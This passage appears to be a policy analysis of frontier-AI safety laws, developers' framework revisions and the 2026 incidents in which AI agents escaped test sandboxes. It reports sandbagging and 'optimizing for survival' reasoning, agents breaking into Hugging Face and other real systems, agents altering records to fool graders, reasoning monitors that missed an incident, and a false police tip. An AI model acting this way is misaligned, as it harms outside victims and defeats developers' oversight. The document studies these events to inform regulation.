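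MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the three states' definitions and enforcement were nearly identical, and reported that OpenAI supported the shared approach as the basis for a national standard. The similarity simplifies compliance, since a developer can write one framework and one system card for all three states. It is less useful for the level-playing-field argument, because New York and Illinois set the same thresholds as California and define the same incidents, so their laws reach hardly any company or kind of misbehavior that SB 53 did not already cover. They add faster reporting, somewhat larger fines and, in Illinois, an auditor.

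### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Regulators can also designate models on other grounds, such as their number of users. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so a small company with a powerful model, the case that worried California's business groups, could come under the European rules while escaping most or all of SB 53.

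The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the act's requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks, including loss of control, for every such model. They send the results to the Commission's AI Office in a report on each model, and publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California, by contrast, requires developers to publish a report on every new frontier model they release.

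The code's incident deadlines depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach can include a model copying its own weights out of the company. A model deceiving its developer would probably not alone trigger an incident report, even if the deception revealed a serious danger. Serious property damage must be reported in Europe, but SB 53 requires a report only if the damage is catastrophic in scale.

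| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior reportable as an incident before it causes harm | Deception of the developer, outside designed tests, that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Mainly serious security breaches, including a model copying itself out |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES, in confidence | Office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Emergency management agency and attorney general, in confidence | AI Office |
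| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines do. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, a fine of 3 percent would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can impose such a fine on a company that breaks the AI Act, whether or not the company has signed the code.

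*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a consensus forming among these laws and similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, centered on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Under the laws, developers generally publish their plans and summaries of their tests, while accounts of what went wrong in practice go to officials rather than the public.

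### What confidentiality does to the candor penalty

California's legislators kept incident reports confidential for security reasons, writing in the act that public disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The business groups worried that even confidential summaries might reach criminals or foreign governments, and quoted the California Report's advice to notify the companies that can fix a vulnerability before publishing its details. These arguments are about security, but confidentiality also changes the incentives for candor.

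In the two-developer example, a fine of $1 million with a 20 percent chance of detection was too small to make A publish bad news. But A loses no customers by filing a confidential report. If the report costs $100,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time, A will file it whatever B does, because the expected fine for hiding the incident is $200,000. SB 53's modest penalty may therefore be enough for incident reports, even though it is too small to make a company publish something that would drive its customers away.

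Developers still face some of the penalty for disclosing. The exemption covers requests under the public records law, but nothing in the act stops a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy of a report in a lawsuit. Legislators who receive a report from Cal OES could also discuss it at a hearing and name the company.

Anonymized totals make it harder to compare developers. Suppose five large developers report ten incidents of deception in one year. Developer A reports seven because it reviews everything its models do internally. B reports three. C, D and E report none, in C's case because it hardly monitors its models. If the reports were public, A would look the worst of the five and C would look as good as any. With an anonymized total, the public learns only that the developers reported ten incidents. A's diligence no longer makes it look worse than the others, but customers cannot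 see that C reported none, so they have no reason to ask why.

A Cal OES official who reads all ten reports would notice that three companies had sent none, and might suspect that some of them were not looking for incidents. The act requires the office to review the reports it receives, but gives it no power to order a company to monitor its models or to explain why it sent no reports. American road-safety regulators could open an investigation into Tesla after reading incomplete crash reports. Cal OES, however, would have to persuade the attorney general that C had broken the law, and C may not have broken it, since a developer has to report only the incidents it discovers.

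Confidential AI reports give a company no commercial reason to do better, just as hygiene scores gave Los Angeles restaurants none before they had to post grade cards. The AI reports also rely on what the company says about itself, whereas county inspectors checked the restaurants.

There are so few companies that if the anonymized annual summary described an incident in any detail, people in the industry could probably guess whose it was. Cal OES therefore has a reason to write as little as possible. A bare count of incidents would protect the developer that reported, but it would also leave the public wondering about all the others, including any that had nothing to report.

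Any developer may publish an incident that it has reported in confidence. It might do so to warn others or to protect a reputation for openness. But none of the three states requires rival developers to publish their incidents, so the developer would be alone in facing the reaction of customers, journalists and legislators.

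## How developers complied and revised their commitments, January to September 2026

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and the risk of a model sabotaging its developer's work or escaping its control. It sorts models into tiers by how dangerous their abilities are, and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

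Anthropic kept its new framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public safety document that dates from 2023. The company wrote that it would use the new framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, while the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practice should be. SB 53's duty to comply covers only the new framework, so California would find it much harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

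### Anthropic's two documents

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, which dropped some of its strongest commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their safety frameworks, compares the old and new wording. Under the previous version, Anthropic would pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed stronger security, and would wait until that security was in place. In the new version, such promises depend on competitors. For example, Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

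In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justified loosening the policy by describing "a collective action problem": if one developer paused for safety while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Supporters of SB 53 had used much the same reasoning about disclosure. But the law does not require any developer to match another's precautions, so it did not remove the competitive pressure Anthropic described.

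In the same revision, Anthropic expanded its disclosures by promising to publish risk reports every three to six months, and it aimed to have outside experts review them. The reports cover its public models and, going beyond SB 53, at least those internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic's commitments on security audits became vaguer when they moved from its voluntary policy to its legal compliance framework. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected the audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sample-based audits of its controls, and periodic tests by leading outside experts. In the compliance framework, it wrote that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed, and it listed activities such as penetration testing. The attorney general can enforce the newer wording, but a violation would be harder to prove.

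Changes to the legally binding framework are also harder to check than changes to the voluntary policy. Anthropic revised the framework three times between March and July 2026. In March it changed the risk tiers in all four categories, and in both June and July it changed the threshold for models that automate AI research. The changelog lists these revisions, but Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the framework by the time Zhu collected the documents. By contrast, Anthropic has published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for each revision of the voluntary policy since version 3.0.

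### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The company assessed it under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and links them to safeguards. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because its tests could not rule out that the model could automate serious attacks. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 percent of the simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor.

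GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating for cybersecurity risk led to the first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with this rating, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

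OpenAI had raised the issue itself in the model's system card, writing that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". Readers might think that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards before staff could use it internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

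This interpretation depends on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests of this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. When it updated the framework in 2025, it had listed long-range autonomy among the subjects for which it was still developing tests. OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out the danger, but it was less cautious about autonomy, relying on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment to conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary.

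Critics also disputed that the wording was unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rules had been unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This second criticism is stronger because it applies whichever reading of the framework is right. OpenAI knew of the problem when it wrote the system card and could have amended the framework before the release.

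The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan's February 10 article reports no official finding. A ruling would have shown other developers whether a company can explain after the fact what its framework was supposed to mean.

### Why precise promises carry more risk

The Midas Project took much of its evidence from OpenAI's own publications. OpenAI had promised safeguards for a particular rating and announced that the model had earned that rating. OpenAI also disclosed in the system card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not fully safeguard against the risks of that use. The watchdog would have had less to cite if OpenAI had promised or disclosed less.

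Suppose developer A writes in its framework, "Before staff use any model rated High in cybersecurity, we will install controls that stop it from tampering with our systems, and an outside group will test them." Developer B writes, "We apply appropriate safeguards." Both then use equally capable models without such controls. Anyone who learns the facts can see that A broke its promise, while B can argue that it judged no further safeguards appropriate.

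If the state has an 80 percent chance of proving a violation against A and a 5 percent chance against B, A's highest expected fine is $800,000 and B's is $50,000. Their conduct was identical, so B's is $750,000 lower only because B promised less. A could avoid the fine by installing the controls, but it could also delete the promise before using the model. SB 53 allows this as long as A publishes the change and its reasons.

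Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Johnston meant that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. But because companies choose their own plans, a company can easily avoid the embarrassment next time by choosing an easier one.

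The fine is probably a minor concern for a company of OpenAI's size. A news story about a possible violation may matter more, and so may the risk that a plaintiff will quote the broken promise. Developers also have reasons to be precise. Customers and prospective employees may value a specific promise, and because New York requires detail, its regulator will have grounds to object to wording like B's.

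### OpenAI's separate legal framework

On May 28, 2026, almost four months after the dispute began, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had divided its documents this way before anyone accused OpenAI of a breach, so the dispute may not be the reason for OpenAI's decision.

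Much of the new framework's wording is closer to developer B's than to A's. OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate safety mitigations" and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and says it "may" consult outside experts. For loss of control, it describes three tiers of ability. The second includes models that can reliably evade detection even when someone monitors their written reasoning. OpenAI attaches no specific safeguard to any of these tiers, and calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improving AI.

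If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose today, a critic relying on the legal framework would have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were not appropriate or that the remaining risk was unacceptable. The more specific promises in the Preparedness Framework might fall outside SB 53's duty to comply. The act's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to those promises, since the ban is not limited to statements in the legal framework.

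OpenAI has continued to publish information that its legal framework does not require. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company, applying its voluntary framework, could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that pre-release tests missed and staff discovered while using a model internally.

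Both companies disclose more than the law requires. But some of their most specific promises about safeguards are in voluntary documents, which the companies can loosen more freely and the state may be unable to enforce. For safeguards, the split between legally required and voluntary documents does look like a way to minimize legal risk, whether or not either company intended it. It also weakens one of the main benefits that supporters expected from SB 53, which was that companies could no longer abandon voluntary commitments when competition made them inconvenient.

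### How much revision goes unannounced

Zhu's study measures how easily an outsider can notice such changes in frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, whether as firmly as "must" or as loosely as "may". A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firm it is, what the company discloses or what happens as a result.

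For each material change, Zhu asked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change is announced if the account makes clear that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or its general type, without giving the substance or direction of the change. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate comes in a strict and a lenient form:

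Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

These figures cover eight of the twelve pairs. The other four are from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions.

Meta fully announced that it had weakened its rule for high-risk models, stating in its changelog that the rule had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Google DeepMind's 2025 revision removed a numerical example, a doubling of the rate of progress, from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The company reported only that it had "sharpened" its definitions, which Zhu counted as a partial announcement. OpenAI's 2025 revision replaced a commitment to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models with a discretionary clause on outside testing. None of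 the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

The table gives the most recent revision that Zhu traced for each of six developers. The last column leaves out new commitments.

| Framework revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened or removed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
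| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 44 | No account | No account | 71% |

Anthropic explained the main reasons for its February revision at length, but it did not publish a redline, and its explanation left out 27 of the 86 changes. One omitted change removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

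Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added, 57 of them in Meta's revision. If every addition counts as a strengthening, just under half of all material changes were weakenings. But additions and removals are not equally important, and a new promise to hold an annual meeting does not make up for the loss of a promise to pause training.

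Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict count, they failed to fully announce 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. By the lenient count, the rates were 33 and 30 percent. They mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were more likely to leave out the direction when they had weakened something. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide the weakenings, since the staff who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

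### How reliable the silent revision rate is

Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the repeat checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and agreement on that question was too low, by the usual standard, to support even tentative conclusions.

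The lenient rate was especially sensitive to these judgments. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The rates also depend on how changes are counted. When Zhu grouped them by section of the framework, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. It is safe to conclude that developers' accounts leave out a great deal, but the exact percentages are less certain.

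The strict rate was 60 percent for the three pairs completed before January 2026 and 67 percent for the five completed afterward. The study does not test whether SB 53 made revisions more transparent, and the two groups involve different companies and very different revisions. The later rate is still 67 percent without Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the company had already separated from its legal framework. SB 53 requires companies to justify their changes, but they can do so with a general explanation that doesn't list them. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every material change and its direction.

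Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which its changelog described as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the European code both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft went from twice the required frequency to the minimum. This is one modest promise by one company, but here a mandate seems to have lowered voluntary practice instead of raising it.

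xAI's revision in June 2026 concerned deception directly. The company had previously set a condition for deploying a model, which was that it be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That was a weak standard, but anyone with access to the model could check it. The new framework replaces it with general criteria that include a margin of security for each risk. Zhu found no published explanation of this or any other change in the revision. The attorney general might reasonably ask xAI for one, although Zhu does not accuse the company of a violation, and SB 53 does not define the material modifications that need a justification.

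### System cards before and after January 2026

Developers make promises in their frameworks but disclose most misbehavior in system cards, which Zhu's study excludes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the Stanford-led project behind the company scores of December 2025, comes closer to measuring the cards, but its 2025 edition appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline. According to Zhu's summary, the index found that developers' transparency improved at first and then declined, so voluntary disclosure was already getting worse when the mandate began.

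Neither the 2025 index nor Zhu's study shows whether Google, Meta or xAI disclosed more misbehavior in their system cards after January 2026. A company's total score in a later edition of the index wouldn't show this either, because the index covers many subjects, including training data, and the total could rise while the company wrote less about deception. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards offer some evidence, but they aren't a systematic measurement.

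OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes unfavorable findings from Apollo Research, the group that had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model rarely deceived people covertly but sometimes sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did worse than it could, on subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it did this without any instruction that gave it a reason to. In some of its reasoning, it wrote about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. When testers explicitly told it to sabotage another model, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2.

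These disclosures are at least as frank as the CAPTCHA story from 2023, but they are poor evidence that SB 53 made OpenAI more open. Apollo compared the results with those of earlier OpenAI models and said its conclusions about scheming were similar to its previous ones, so this kind of testing had begun before the law applied. The card also discusses the risks of using a misaligned model inside the company. OpenAI connected that discussion to the model's High cybersecurity rating and included a section with the same heading in its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

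Anthropic's broad alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4 also predated the law. A month after the mandate began, OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day with reports of very different lengths under the same law. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex was about 33 pages, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 was 212. The difference is partly because OpenAI's model was specialized for programming, and a longer card is not necessarily more honest.

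To make a proper comparison, researchers would check each developer's cards from before and after January 2026 for the same things: whether the developer tested for deception, whether it described the scenario and reported how often the model misbehaved, and whether outsiders ran any of the tests. They would also want cards from developers that the law doesn't cover, because disclosure might have changed without the law as models became more capable.

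There is no agreed set of questions for developers to answer about models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what developers should disclose about this use. The paper suggests reporting how long models work without human direction, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how the models score on misalignment tests. It recognizes that a developer that admits to giving its models a lot of autonomy could attract scrutiny from regulators and the public. It proposes limiting public disclosures to general summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders, but acknowledges that this would not entirely remove the reputational risk.

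## The incidents of summer 2026 and what the law did not reach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems during tests. These intrusions had real victims, and nobody had designed the tests to produce attacks on them, whereas the blackmail test that lawmakers had cited in 2025 involved a fictional engineer in a scenario built to produce blackmail. SB 53 had been in force for half a year, but it probably did not require the companies to report any of the intrusions.

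### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and had tried to cut the models off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) found a way online and looked for the answers to their test, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents shared discoveries on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

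Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it. On July 16, it announced that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues later wrote that Hugging Face had also reported the attack to the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its data. One of OpenAI's own alarms went off on July 19. The next day the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and Hugging Face said its investigation had found traces of OpenAI's internal software. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, one day after making the connection and eight days after the intrusion ended.

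OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. An alarm on June 27 led staff to the hacking test, but they advised that it did not need to stop. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software, so they shut it down and fixed some of its weaknesses. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents were back online a day later. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July 5 problem had not understood the significance of the message board, and called the whole episode a "warning shot".

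### The disclosures that followed

Anthropic started reviewing its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. The review covered 141,006 test runs, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27 and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two organizations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

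Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

In the July post, Anthropic also compared these incidents favorably with OpenAI's, noting that it had found them in its own review, that its models had used an open path instead of breaking out, and that its newest model had stopped when it realized its target was real. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment.

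On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that description. After closer study, it judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model may have stopped by luck, since it continued its attack in most re-runs.

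Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The company said it had rushed the July analysis to disclose quickly. The early report was useful, but its explanation was too favorable to the models.

Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's case, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Google confirmed that its model had entered companies' systems. The Indian Express reported that three companies were affected in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

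Others disclosed some incidents before the developers did. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic published its own study of these runs, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on October 23. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

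| Event | When it happened | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | 3 days, then 8 |
| Earliest of the Claude incidents reported in July | April | Anthropic on July 30 | At least 3 months |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | Anthropic on September 9 | At least 7 months |
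| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July 18 | Police and Anthropic by October 9 | About 12 weeks |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim noticed. In the two older Claude cases, nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incidents.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Politico reported that the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web. Cal OES took the same view at an Assembly hearing on August 10, where Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under the text of the act, the hack clearly falls outside three of the four kinds of incident covered, but the fourth is harder to judge.

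Unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control both count only if someone is killed or injured. Nobody was, so neither category applied, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The July 2025 version might have required OpenAI to report a loss of control if a court treated compromised servers as damaged property.

The category of realized catastrophic harm did not apply because the harm was too small. The act lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as dangerous conduct, but the attack would have had to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary for the legal publication Lawfare, describes the financial harm as limited.

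That leaves deception, which requires that the model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August report partly answered that question. Some agents had tried to erase or alter records so that an automated grader would not notice they had cheated, and they stated this purpose explicitly in their written reasoning. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, and none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors saw.

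The case for this condition is stronger than it was in July, because a grader is one of the developer's means of checking the model's work and the clause does not require the deception to succeed. A company could still argue that a grader only scores a test and so is not a control.

The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking skills on a set task and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the act's wording better, since the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". On KQED's reading, a developer would never have to report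 deception that occurred while it was testing for something else.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with no injuries and little financial loss is far from mass casualties, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk somewhat. The incident arguably met it, since OpenAI (2026) itself called the incident unprecedented, and the act counts both evading a developer's control and attacking computers without supervision among the routes to catastrophe. Still, the developer makes this judgment first, and it could reasonably have decided it had nothing to report.

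Anthropic's four incidents are further from meeting the definition, because the company found no attempt to conceal anything. But Anthropic also tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning led them to conclude that its surroundings were simulated and no one could be harmed. This exposes a gap in the definition, since a model that reasons its way to a false belief can defeat monitoring without using anything a lawyer would readily call a deceptive technique.

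### Why rivals disclosed within weeks

The earlier two-developer example would have predicted silence from OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic published anyway, nine days after OpenAI.

The risk of exposure could account for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing an intrusion costs a company $6 million if it is the first to disclose and $2 million if another company has already disclosed one. Getting caught hiding an intrusion costs $20 million. The chance of getting caught is normally 5 percent, but it rises to 15 percent when journalists, officials and possible victims start looking.

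| | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone discloses | $6 million | $1 million | Silence |
| After a rival discloses | $2 million | $3 million | Disclosure |

In this example, neither safety in numbers nor fear of discovery would have been enough alone to prompt disclosure. With only safety in numbers, disclosure would have cost $2 million and silence $1 million. With only fear of discovery, disclosure would have cost $6 million and silence $3 million. Both changes happen at once when a rival comes forward, so the order of announcements doesn't show how much each contributed.

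Anthropic says OpenAI's case prompted it to look, and the dates fit. Like the uninformed managers in Dye's theory, a company that did not know of an intrusion could not have been hiding it. But this explains only why Anthropic learned of the incidents in July, not why it published them when it could have told the victims privately.

Fear that the victims would come forward first does not explain Anthropic's disclosure well, because the two victims it had reached had detected nothing. Anthropic had more reason to worry about leaks. Irregular, the outside company whose test environment was involved, took part in the review, and any organization Anthropic notified could have gone to the press.

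Official pressure was also building, but its timing limits how much of the disclosures it can explain. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3, after Anthropic had published. But according to CFO Dive, the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require incident reports, was already before the House by the end of the week of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic could therefore expect questions before anyone had sent it a letter. Meta and Google disclosed later, when such questions were more likely.

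CFO Dive also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to go public has a strong legal reason not to hide a serious incident from future investors. Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, since its July post gave several reasons to think its incidents were milder than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's announcement is weaker evidence of voluntary disclosure than it first appears. Hugging Face had made the attack public five days earlier and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. By July 20, OpenAI could choose how to describe the attack, but it was unlikely to keep its role secret. It also faced pressure to say more. Fortune (2026) reported three days after the announcement that AI executives were demanding details of how the hack had happened.

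Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta's and Google's later reports make a pattern more plausible, but they come only from companies that chose to disclose. KQED had warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had no such incidents, and two of those companies later reported some. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developers that have reported nothing looked and found nothing, found something and did not disclose it, or never looked.

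Arnold and Llerena expected companies that volunteered information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI did receive a letter from the attorneys general and, in November, a lawsuit from California. But its incident was the most serious of those disclosed, so it is unclear from its case how much of the scrutiny resulted from its candor.

### The Philadelphia tip

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behavior. Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, and said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organizations, partly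 at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

One of the organizations became known anyway. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out an assignment to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police never received it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

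Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* covered the story and described Anthropic's report as still to come. The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip, so they do not measure how long it knew about the tip without telling the police. Within three days of finding the July intrusions, it had notified its testing partner and begun contacting the victims. The police still had good reason to object to hearing so late, because a detective who had received the tip could have spent part of the summer following a false lead.

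The tip would fall far short of SB 53's threshold for a report, because the model misled the police rather than its developer and nothing about the episode suggested a catastrophe. The episode is still a clear case of spontaneous misbehavior, because the task was not designed to test honesty and the form was real.

The press reaction is some evidence of the candor penalty. No one was hurt and no detective read the tip, but the headline of Landymore (2026), *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, was harsher than the outcome would suggest. The agencies that remained anonymous could not produce stories like that. A developer that wants to avoid such coverage has a reason to leave names out, even when its stated reasons are sound.

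Anthropic has promised to publish such findings regularly, with clear criteria for what it will report and when. OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior in September, according to Fortune. Both companies are reporting some of the lesser incidents that state law leaves out, and each decides which ones to include.

### Near misses and voluntary reports

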